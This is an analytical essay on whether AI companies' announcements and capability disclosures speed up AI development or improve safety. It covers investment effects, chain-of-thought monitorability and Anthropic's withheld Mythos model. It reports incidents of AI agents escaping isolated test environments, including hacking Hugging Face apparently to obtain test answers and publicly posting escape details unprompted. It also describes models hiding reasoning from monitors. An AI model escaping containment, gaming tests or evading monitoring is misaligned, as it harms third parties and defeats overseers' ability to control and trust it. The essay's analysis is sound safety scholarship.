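He didn't think the case was clear-cut, and called his view a best guess. Companies need to recruit and raise funds, which he said made for tricky trade-offs. He allowed that earlier AI might be better if the wrong government would otherwise take the lead, or if waiting meant that powerful AI arrived when far more computing power was available, so that everything then happened faster. Speeding up the field might also be worthwhile if it made a particular careful company more likely to win. He disclosed that his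 wife, Daniela Amodei, worked at Anthropic and owned equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in early 2025. That July, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argued that only a competitive frontier company can reduce risk in some ways. Such a company can develop safeguards cheap enough for rivals to copy, such as Anthropic's classifiers for blocking jailbreaks. It can attract talent by being responsible, which pushes competitors to be responsible too. It can also tell the world what it learns from watching powerful models in use. He added that companies have some advantages over nonprofits in policy, because politicians often want to know how a rule will affect business and the economy.

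These are reasons to be at the frontier, and they depend on publicity to very different degrees. Anthropic has to publish its safeguards and findings about risk for others to use them, but it doesn't need an exciting demonstration to do that. Karnofsky's point about politicians comes closest to showing that commercial success is useful in itself, although it rests on his own impression.

Karnofsky also answered his old fear about careless companies, at least in part. By 2025 he thought that many developers were racing because they wanted to, and that if everyone who shared his concerns left the field, progress would slow only slightly, because others would take up most of the investment and much of the talent. If so, publicity from a careful company can't do much harm by bringing in careless ones, because they are already there. But the careless companies could still use more money, and Karnofsky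 still said he would like AI to move more slowly. One can believe that Anthropic should compete but advertise less. He doesn't seem to have withdrawn his advice about flashy demos, though it must be harder to maintain while he works for a company that produces many of them.

The interview also complicates the idea that safety needs enormous revenue. Karnofsky said a company could pay "very small amounts" of what people call the safety tax, the cost of being careful, and get very big benefits. He compared this to solar power, which needed heavy research spending at first but later became competitive on its own. If he is right, Anthropic would not be wrong to spend only a small share of its money on safety. But it could then pay for much of this work with far less income, and the real purpose of the extra billions would be to keep its models at the frontier. Asked whether competition might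 eventually force the company to put everything into keeping up, he called it "a very strong possibility".

He was open about his conflict of interest and said that outsiders need not trust any AI company. His view is still useful because he has seen the company from inside, but it can't replace the missing figures.

### Do announcements move capital?

In 2025 Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi published an event study of US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. An event study compares a price's movement around an announcement with its normal movement. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Under standard theory, yields should have risen if investors had taken the releases as news of much faster growth. In the economists' model, the fall means that investors expected less growth in consumption, or saw a smaller chance of extreme outcomes such as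 human extinction or an end to scarcity.

Lower yields make borrowing a little cheaper for businesses generally, including those that build data centres. The study measured prices, so it can't show that anyone built more data centres because of a release. It also can't separate the effect of a model's release from that of the publicity, since the two usually came together.

It is hard to tell how much publicity contributes to a funding round. Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation just under $1 trillion by the time it filed a draft registration in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC*. Coverage of its agents may have helped, but large private investors can usually ask to see a company's accounts, and revenue growth like Anthropic's would presumably impress them more than a launch post. Investors also gave Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence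 billions of dollars even though it had not launched anything.

Supply contracts are better evidence of investment caused by sales. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business, up from the $114.5 billion it had stated a week earlier. Google can plan and finance data centres around a signed contract, which it can't do with a rise in a share price. But some of the investment would have happened anyway, because Google uses its own computing power and could sell spare capacity to another AI company. Publicity is responsible only for investment that depended on the demand it created from Anthropic.

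Developers also promote their financial prospects directly to investors. The media scholar Dave Karpf objected to Amodei's September call for a slowdown partly because Anthropic was then preparing to tell investors about a market worth more than $30 trillion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks that a contest for market share and investors' cash is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. The $30 trillion figure contains almost no information about how agents work, but it may encourage competitors more than any benchmark. A safety-focused developer that wanted to avoid hype could start by toning down its financial forecasts.

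### Public shareholders and the November pause

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81 billion. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the offering as the largest on record. Existing shareholders planned to sell some of the stock, so not all the money went to the company.

The new shareholders have little formal power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders. Axios suggested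 in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that the company's legal duties might lead some investors to discount the stock.

Investors can still put pressure on the company by selling their shares. A low share price makes it more expensive to raise money and makes employees' stock less valuable, at a time when the company needs both cash and staff. In 2023, Karnofsky worried about running a company while angry employees and investors asked about the value of their shares. His remedy was to choose investors carefully, but anyone with a brokerage account can now buy Anthropic's stock.

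Anthropic seems to have adjusted its tone for the filing's audience. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He took the company's central business plan to be using AI to build better AI, and concluded that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. About a month later, Amodei announced the pretraining delay, which Anthropic undertook on its own initiative. Either the filing made the company sound less cautious than it was, or the company changed its mind.

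Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7% after the announcement, when the market opened on 30 November. They closed up 15.86% at $106.45, their highest close so far, according to *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), a Korean report on the day's trading. The Nasdaq Composite index gained only 1.45%, so the general market explains little of the rise.

The day's gain may not show that investors like restraint, because other things happened that day. Reuters reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, a striking capability. Shares in the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks rose more than 10%, and Alphabet's rose 7.4%. Traders may have been buying Anthropic for what its models could do. The essay was also out before trading began, so its effect should mostly have appeared in the opening price, but more than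 half of the day's gain came later.

The stock was also volatile. It opened 34% above its $83 offer price on the first day, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026), but by the second day it was trading at around $86. It later fell below the offer price, so some of the buyers on 30 November may have been looking for a bargain. The shares had risen 10.98% on the previous trading day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026), when there was no pause to explain the gain. An event study requires an estimate of how much a stock normally moves, and Anthropic's had been trading for only seven days.

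The rise brought Anthropic no money directly, because investors were trading with one another, but it made future fundraising easier. The company's market value went up by $190 billion to $1.42 trillion, so selling new shares worth 1% of the company would have raised about $14.2 billion instead of $12.3 billion. If restraint caused some of the increase, announcing a pause can help a company raise capital much as announcing an agent can, and Anthropic may spend that capital on the same data centres.

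Anthropic's pause suggests that a short delay need not scare shareholders away, which makes it harder for executives at other companies to cite their investors as a reason not to try one. But the six-week pause cost Anthropic no immediate revenue, because it delayed a model that nobody could buy yet and the company kept selling all its existing agents. Amodei says the company has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but it did so before it had public shareholders. Withholding a finished agent that customers were waiting to pay for would be a harder test of those shareholders' support.

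## Does telling the world what agents can do make it safer?

Telling the world what agents can do probably makes it safer if people hear about failures and limits as well as successes, and if somebody acts on the information. The best-known argument for openness is *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in July 2023. ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, asked him to write it, though he spoke only for himself. He believed that sharing what language-model agents can and can't do would significantly reduce the risks from powerful AI, even if it also drew more investment into the field.

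Christiano was thinking more about evaluators than product launches. He wanted them to share their test tasks, the agents' results, and frank descriptions of what the agents did well and badly. He also thought they could reveal details of a scaffold if their results were hard to explain otherwise, although this might help others build slightly better agents. ARC Evals was more cautious, and left out the transcripts and the details of the agents when it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude shortly afterwards. Christiano thought it should eventually share considerably more.

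Christiano made two independent claims. He argued that understanding AI's capabilities is valuable enough to outweigh some acceleration, and that faster progress in agents does little harm, and may even help, compared with faster progress in the underlying models.

### The value of understanding

A developer that underestimates its own model will take too few precautions. For instance, how well a company should guard a model against theft depends on how much harm a thief could do with it. Even a company that tries to be careful can go wrong. Christiano gave the example of a developer that wrongly believes its model can't tell a test from the real world, which looks prescient now that Anthropic's newest models often seem to notice when they are being tested.

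He expected governments to respond to dangerous capabilities too. He thought information about capabilities would matter more to policymakers than to investors or researchers, unless a major "warning shot" came first, such as an AI system taking over a data centre.

He had several reasons for thinking that publishing would speed up AI development only modestly. People who build models already have a good sense of what their models can do, so a published evaluation mostly informs everyone else. Those who want to scale up AI as fast as possible were already running short of chips, money and trained staff, so getting more people excited would have less and less effect. He also doubted that progress depended much on any one idea becoming public. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before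 it answers.

Christiano guessed that realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent, and that the benefits of sharing information were five to ten times as large as the downsides. He called the second figure a wild guess, and it is useful mainly for showing that he thought the benefits were much larger. If the benefits were a tenth of what he supposed, they would no longer exceed the downsides.

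One commenter was much less sure than Christiano that better agents were harmless, but agreed that understanding what agents can do is valuable, and thought this was enough to justify publishing a lot about evaluations. Christiano replied that either claim alone would justify publishing, and that perhaps he should have put the one about understanding first.

Another commenter thought the answer depended on what people would have tried anyway. In 2023 somebody set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. If people are going to do that with every new model, an evaluator should try it first under controlled conditions. Building a more capable agent of this kind that nobody else would have built is harder to defend.

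The argument that publicity improves understanding is weaker for a company's launch post than for METR's evaluations. A launch post reaches many people outside the field, as Christiano wanted, but the company chooses the examples, and Karnofsky's worry that hype gives people a skewed picture fully applies. Outsiders can also test an agent once it is on sale, so the developer's disclosures matter most for internal models and accidents.

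### Are agents safer than larger models?

Christiano's second claim is about building better agents, so it bears on publicity only to the extent that publicity leads people to build them. The agents of 2023 were programs like AutoGPT, which had a language model break a goal into steps and carry them out one at a time. The steps were in ordinary language, and the model chose steps a person would probably approve of. Christiano thought people could check such a system much more easily than one large model that did everything internally. Better agents would also let people reach any given level of ability with weaker models, which he considered less likely to be deceptive.

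He also worried about what he called an overhang. Companies were spending billions on larger models, and if they spent only millions on agents, a small investment in agents later could suddenly make AI much more capable. Improving agents early would leave fewer easy gains for later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day in 2023 through better agents would slow it by half a day later. He also guessed that a day in that later period, when researchers could study powerful systems directly, would be worth about twice as much as a day in 2023.

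On those figures, the world loses one day and later gets back half a day that is worth double, so it breaks even. If later time is worth four times as much, the world gains the equivalent of one day overall. But if it gets back only a tenth of a day, later time has to be worth ten times as much just to break even. Christiano was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 for the fraction of time regained. He strongly discouraged speeding up agents to improve safety.

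The overhang argument is much weaker now than it was in 2023. Christiano noted that speeding up a neglected area slows later progress more than speeding up a heavily funded one, because the neglected area has more room to grow later. Agents are now among the most heavily funded products in the industry. By his reasoning, an announcement that draws more money into them in 2026 should slow later progress less than it would have in 2023.

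Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, accepted that sharing information about capabilities was probably good overall but disagreed that better agents were good for safety. He expected companies to train agents end to end with reinforcement learning, which means rewarding the whole system for completing complicated tasks, whether or not people can follow the steps. He thought agents built this way would be among the hardest to audit. He also predicted that models' written reasoning would become a less accurate record of what they were doing. Christiano guessed that end-to-end training would make only a small difference to performance, and offered to bet that models would gain more and more from reasoning in writing and from using tools.

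Around the time of this argument, OpenAI was getting results directly relevant to it. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that in mid-2023 an internal project first made OpenAI confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models, which learn to form their own chains of thought. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, partly wondering "how to alert people to the significance of this". OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. For more than a year, outsiders argued about where agents were heading without seeing some of the best evidence. This supports Christiano's first claim but weakens his second, since he seems to have underrated this kind of training partly because he couldn't see how well it worked.

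So Habryka was right about how companies would train agents. But for a few years Christiano was right that people could still read much of the result, because reasoning models reasoned in ordinary language and performed better when they reasoned for longer. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitoring a model's written reasoning is a better way to spot misbehaviour than monitoring its actions alone. Frontier models were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), whose co-authors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and METR, called the ability to monitor reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety.

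### The argument over Astra

The opportunity began to look more fragile when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head", and he found this extremely concerning.

Astra's design may be part of the explanation. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI used a looped transformer in part of the model. An ordinary reasoning model writes out each step as text, then uses that text to produce the next step. A looped transformer passes its intermediate results through the same group of layers several times before it writes anything, so some of the reasoning never appears in words. In some studies, looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50%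 to 90% less computing power. Hiding part of the reasoning can also make a model harder for rivals to distil, so developers have commercial reasons to prefer a model whose reasoning people can't fully read.

Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited its use of the method so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible. The company acknowledged that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but said it hadn't intended this (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). Pachocki also told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder.

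The public learned about the looped design from a press report, and people on both sides worried about what rivals would do with the news. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Several experts who spoke to Kahn worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. The design is a fairly clear information hazard, because rivals now know that a leading company found the method good enough for its best model. But outsiders could object to the change only because they had heard about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, responded by urging Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

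Pachocki had already publicly supported this kind of disclosure. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that he co-wrote the 2025 paper, which asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are.

Two months after Astra's release, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what they write. Base models that were better at predicting text also reasoned better without writing, as did models with some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. The paper describes both measures as imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their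 written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

Christiano's comparison still partly holds given these findings. If stronger base models do more of their thinking without writing it out, it is safer to get a given result from a weaker model with a good scaffold than from a stronger model on its own. But companies put their strongest models inside their best scaffolds, and news that agents sell well gives them a reason to improve both. Christiano's second claim is therefore a poor defence of publicizing agents in 2026, and the case for openness has to depend on the value of understanding.

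### Will anyone act on the information?

Open Philanthropy faced a practical version of this question when it decided whether to fund benchmarks for agents, and it surveyed people about whether doing so would speed up AI. Governments can use a good benchmark to learn how capable agents are, but developers can also use it as a target, and investors can use it to see what they might be able to sell.

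Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that nobody had a workable plan for what to do after discovering that AI had become dangerous. He predicted that developers would either continue until it was too late, perhaps training their models in ways that made inspection tools ineffective, or realize they were in serious trouble and slow down drastically. He would rather have put the effort into setting hard limits on capabilities immediately. Evaluations could help set and enforce such limits, but he didn't expect people to use them that way.

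Habryka was fairly confident that slowing AI down was good. He was unconvinced by one reason people give for not minding if very powerful AI comes sooner, which is that present-day humanity is especially well placed to handle it. He also thought people should talk openly about the danger of extinction. These views are compatible, because a person can warn the public about AI without helping anyone measure and improve it.

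Soares's objection is more serious for Christiano, because better understanding reduces risk only if a company, a government or the public acts differently as a result. In 2023 Christiano could offer little evidence that they would, beyond the growing interest in AI policy at the time, but events in 2026 provide more.

### Developing AI in secret

A company can endanger people with a model it hasn't announced. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) criticizes concentrating safety tests just before release. Thieves could steal an unreleased model, employees could misuse it, and an agent working inside the company could pursue goals that nobody gave it. Testing just before release makes sense for a car or a toy, which mainly endangers the people who use it. A company that announces models only on release exposes the public to the risks of unreleased models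 without their knowledge or consent.

METR accepted that keeping a model secret provides some protection, since thieves are less likely to target one they haven't heard of, so it did not ask companies to reveal everything. It compared the right approach to how security researchers handle a newly found software flaw, which they report responsibly but don't announce immediately. It said companies should publish their rules for deciding when to build a more powerful model and when to disclose a dangerous capability, and should protect whistleblowers so that outsiders can trust that the companies follow those rules.

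Kokotajlo went further, arguing that training artificial general intelligence in secret would be both unsafe and unethical. He had once thought that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but came to believe they would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expected the Chinese government to find out whatever the American public knew. He noted that the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He suggested that companies publish the most relevant internal measurements, let employees talk about how the company uses its own models, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to models still in internal use.

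A critic replied that these measures would reveal a lot to competitors. Internal measurements point to promising lines of research and help companies raise very large sums, and access to a model lets competitors distill it. American companies also probably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they might be able to keep secrets from one another. The critic added that information should ideally flow from reckless companies to careful ones, but it would flow the other way if the careful companies are the ones that volunteer to be open.

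A supporter of openness answered that people in the industry and their investors mostly know what is happening already, but the wider public doesn't, and without a credible source people can dismiss the rumours as hype. The supporter also distinguished between one company opening up alone, which may well hurt it, and a rule that applies to every company. The critic was sympathetic to much of this, but estimated a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would on balance make companies spend less on safety.

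The critic suggested that the disagreement might be about how large the speed-up would be, but gave no figure. The supporter thought the main question was whether American companies would spend more on safety if their American rivals were further behind, and how that compared with the other benefits of openness, such as involving more people outside the industry. The case for disclosing a model's existence, behaviour and internal use seems stronger than the case for disclosing detailed research measurements. Rivals can do little with the news that a company's agents have been misbehaving, whereas a graph of which training methods work best could save them months.

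### OpenAI's agents attack other companies

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI revealed in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026) that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack computer systems, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. One of them was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so this was the kind of danger METR had warned about eighteen months earlier.

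The incident also counts against Christiano's optimism about agents. He had written that even 2023 models would avoid plans that people considered unacceptable, and that agents might become about as useful as people before anyone saw serious cheating of this sort. But the agents' written reasoning was helpful afterwards. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading it was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

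OpenAI said it was sharing early findings to help defenders understand the attack and to show people what models could now do. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, called the post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* The post did invite security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models, but it would be hard to write an honest account of the attack without making the models sound impressive. An admission can be both useful and self-serving, though few companies would choose to advertise their models with this one.

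Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives asked for a fuller explanation, including how the model had justified its actions, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour and published a full report on 26 August, which Washenko (2026) covered in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*.

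The later disclosures changed the meaning of the first. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI initially understood the attack mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The July post alone showed that the models were good at hacking, which is a reason to patch software. The later finding raises doubts about whether developers can control their agents at all, and the public might never have heard it if OpenAI had stopped after one post.

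Calls for a slowdown grew louder after the July disclosure. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to back an international system for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories said competition made it impossible for any company to slow down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had led the company to pause its own training. In September Amodei cited the incident in his own call to slow down. His other reason was that AI had started to speed up its own development. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

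Altman would have known about the breach even if OpenAI had told nobody, so his change of mind shows little about the effect of publicity. Without the disclosure, Amodei, employees of other companies and officials in Washington would have known only that some agent had attacked Hugging Face, at least until investigators traced it. Many would probably have assumed that a criminal was behind it. They could have learned that nobody had ordered the attack only from OpenAI or from a leak.

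Axios also traces the movement back to earlier disclosures, including Anthropic's statement in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code and that the world needed a way to pause AI together, so the July disclosure added to existing pressure. But Amodei named the incident and acknowledged that similar but milder things had happened at Anthropic. This is about as strong as evidence of this kind gets, and it somewhat supports Christiano against Soares, because influential people did learn something and change their position.

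They were slower to change what they did. OpenAI released Astra six weeks after the disclosure, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 by early November. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found few people ready to acknowledge the incident's implications in the days that followed. The disclosure could also have encouraged rivals and attackers, because it revealed that OpenAI had a stronger unreleased model and that its agents could carry out long, complicated attacks. But neither group learned much about how to build such a model, and an outside victim had already made part of the story public.

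OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", according to Muncaster (2026) in Infosecurity Magazine. Christiano had used the same phrase in 2023 for the kind of event that would make evaluations less important to policy. But this one first became public because the agents had attacked somebody else, and a company can keep such an incident secret if it happens entirely on its own computers.

### OpenAI publishes its pretraining loss

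On 22 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed a record of its pretraining loss, which rivals might find more useful (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). The loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, on average, so lower is better. (Perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent, on average, to choosing between two equally likely options.) OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training.

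Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. The calculation leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model.

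The second line covers only about nine months, so the exact ratio could change a lot with a few more models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the graph's shape came from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), doubted this but thought it possible, and noted that OpenAI had admitted using only a little test data. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company also changed how its models split text into pieces, and it isn't clear that the graph corrects for this. But none of these problems obviously explains a change that began in early 2026.

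Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He hoped that developers would adopt the loss as a common metric and use it in agreements to pace their progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the loss was a natural thing to track and set limits on, and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and said this was more than Anthropic did.

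Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining still improves models. A company unsure whether to spend billions on a larger training run now has more reason to do it, and so do its investors. Google and Anthropic probably learned less, because they can already tell from their own loss figures whether their pretraining is improving. They also can't work out exactly how far ahead or behind they are without OpenAI's private code to test their models on. Pachocki's graph doesn't explain how the model was trained, so OpenAI gave competitors little to copy compared with the Fermat announcement, which included a description of the scaffold.

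Governments and safety researchers learned that at least one part of AI progress had sped up sharply, which they couldn't have discovered by using a product. OpenAI's study from twelve days earlier made the news more worrying. If models with a lower loss are better at reasoning silently, a faster fall in the loss suggests that developers will lose the ability to read their agents' reasoning sooner than they expected.

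The loss would make a poor speed limit by itself. Mowshowitz pointed out that it covers only pretraining and so leaves out at least half of what matters. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little by this measure, although in the nearly three years between them agents went from curiosities to products that companies depend on. A limit on the loss would have done almost nothing to slow that change. Loss figures from different companies are also hard to compare, because their models split text differently and learn from different data. Mowshowitz thought each company could begin by publishing how its own loss had changed over time.

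Even an imperfect measure may help companies that want to slow down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race, restraint breaks down when a firm can secretly press ahead for long enough. OpenAI included an internal model that its rivals couldn't have tested. But the measure would only work as a check on cheating if an outside evaluator ran the tests and more than one company took part. Eight days later, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run, but it gave other reasons.

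On the day Anthropic announced that delay, Mowshowitz was calling on it and Google to publish their own figures. Both companies have an obvious reason to hesitate, because a company that reveals its progress is the only one harmed by informing its competitors, while everyone benefits from a better-informed public. Voluntary disclosure of this kind may therefore remain rare, which is an argument for laws that require it of every developer at once.

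## What happened when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but withheld it?

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos in 2026 separated publicity from release more sharply than any launch since GPT-2. In April the company announced a model that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but let only selected organizations use it. In June it sold a model of the same class to the public. The April warning was broadly accurate and prompted some useful work. But most of the early repairs came from the private access, and Anthropic mixed the warning with a good deal of advertising.

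Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Claude Mythos since 24 February, according to its system card. Fortune learned of the model from a data leak in March (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*), so by April the company could no longer keep the model's existence secret. It could still have confirmed the story in a sentence and warned defenders privately, and that is the fairest alternative to compare with what it did.

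On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and a programme for using it to repair important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations, offered participants up to $100 million in free usage, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but hoped to release similar models once it had better safeguards. Its safety framework did not require the programme or the limits on release.

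### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to the system card, the model solved all 35 of the hacking exercises that Anthropic ran from a public set called Cybench, in each of ten tries. On CyberGym, which asks agents to reproduce known flaws in open-source programs, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model.

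Mythos Preview's biggest improvement over Opus 4.6 was in turning software flaws into working attacks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 did this only twice in several hundred attempts on the Firefox browser, while Mythos Preview did it 181 times. According to the system card, though, the test left out some of the browser's normal defences, and almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed.

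The card also disclosed that a tester had told an early version of the model to escape from a sealed computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did so, then posted details of its escape on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws because nobody had fixed them yet. For some, they published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, readers can use the hash to check that the document existed in April and has not changed since. But a hash can't show that a flaw is serious, so for months outsiders had to take most of the claim on trust.

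The team was more open about its scaffold, a simple one it had already used with earlier models, so a rival or an attacker could try something similar. It also revealed that Anthropic had not specifically trained Mythos to attack software, and that the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, any developer that builds a good enough coding agent will get the same skill, whether it wants it or not. That was probably the best reason to warn the public, though it was also encouraging news for anyone who wanted such a model.

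### The charge of fear-based marketing

Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, had written in a memo to staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and a belief that a small elite should control AI. Both executives had an obvious interest in criticizing Anthropic, since the two companies were competing for business customers and each might soon sell shares to the public. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, points out that Altman has also spent a decade describing AI in existential terms.

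Bruce Schneier, a security expert with no such rivalry, called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) and complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. He rejected the idea that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected to being told to trust the company. One of his readers replied that, without the missing data, he couldn't know the claim was false either.

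Altman's phrase could mean that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, or that it used a real danger to sell its products. The announcement itself is fairly good evidence for the second. Anthropic wrote that Mythos had the highest scores of any model on a range of coding tests, listed its price, and named the cloud services that would carry it. None of this would help a bank patch its software. A shorter announcement could have left out the general coding scores and still warned that such models were coming and told people to patch faster. As in Ding's model, a developer that gains customers from its warnings has a reason to publish too many, even if they are all true.

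Anthropic did, however, give up sales to make its point. Bau (2026), an AI researcher, thought OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 felt like theatre because OpenAI had nothing at stake. Anthropic had a finished product that businesses would have paid for. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, argued that selling Mythos to anyone with a credit card would have caused chaos, and credited Anthropic with refusing great power.

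Anthropic's sales show no clear marketing effect from the announcement. By the following week, its reported annualized revenue had already reached $30 billion, more than triple the level at the end of 2025. Over the next nearly four months, it a little more than doubled. Dresser said that Anthropic's accounting inflated the April figure by $8 billion, but the same method would presumably inflate the earlier and later figures too. Because sales were growing faster before the Mythos warning than after it, it is hard to credit the warning for Anthropic's commercial success. Growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, though, so the publicity may still have sold some subscriptions to Opus.

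### What outsiders found

The best independent check came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

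These simulations had no defenders watching the network and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended systems once it had access to them. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A month later it retested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which no earlier model had finished, in three of ten attempts, and did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

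Schneier's claim is hard to reconcile with those results if it covers carrying out whole attacks. It is more plausible for finding flaws, since Anthropic has acknowledged that many publicly available models can find large numbers of them, though not the most sophisticated ones. Headlines about thousands of newly discovered flaws therefore emphasized the less unusual of Mythos's two abilities.

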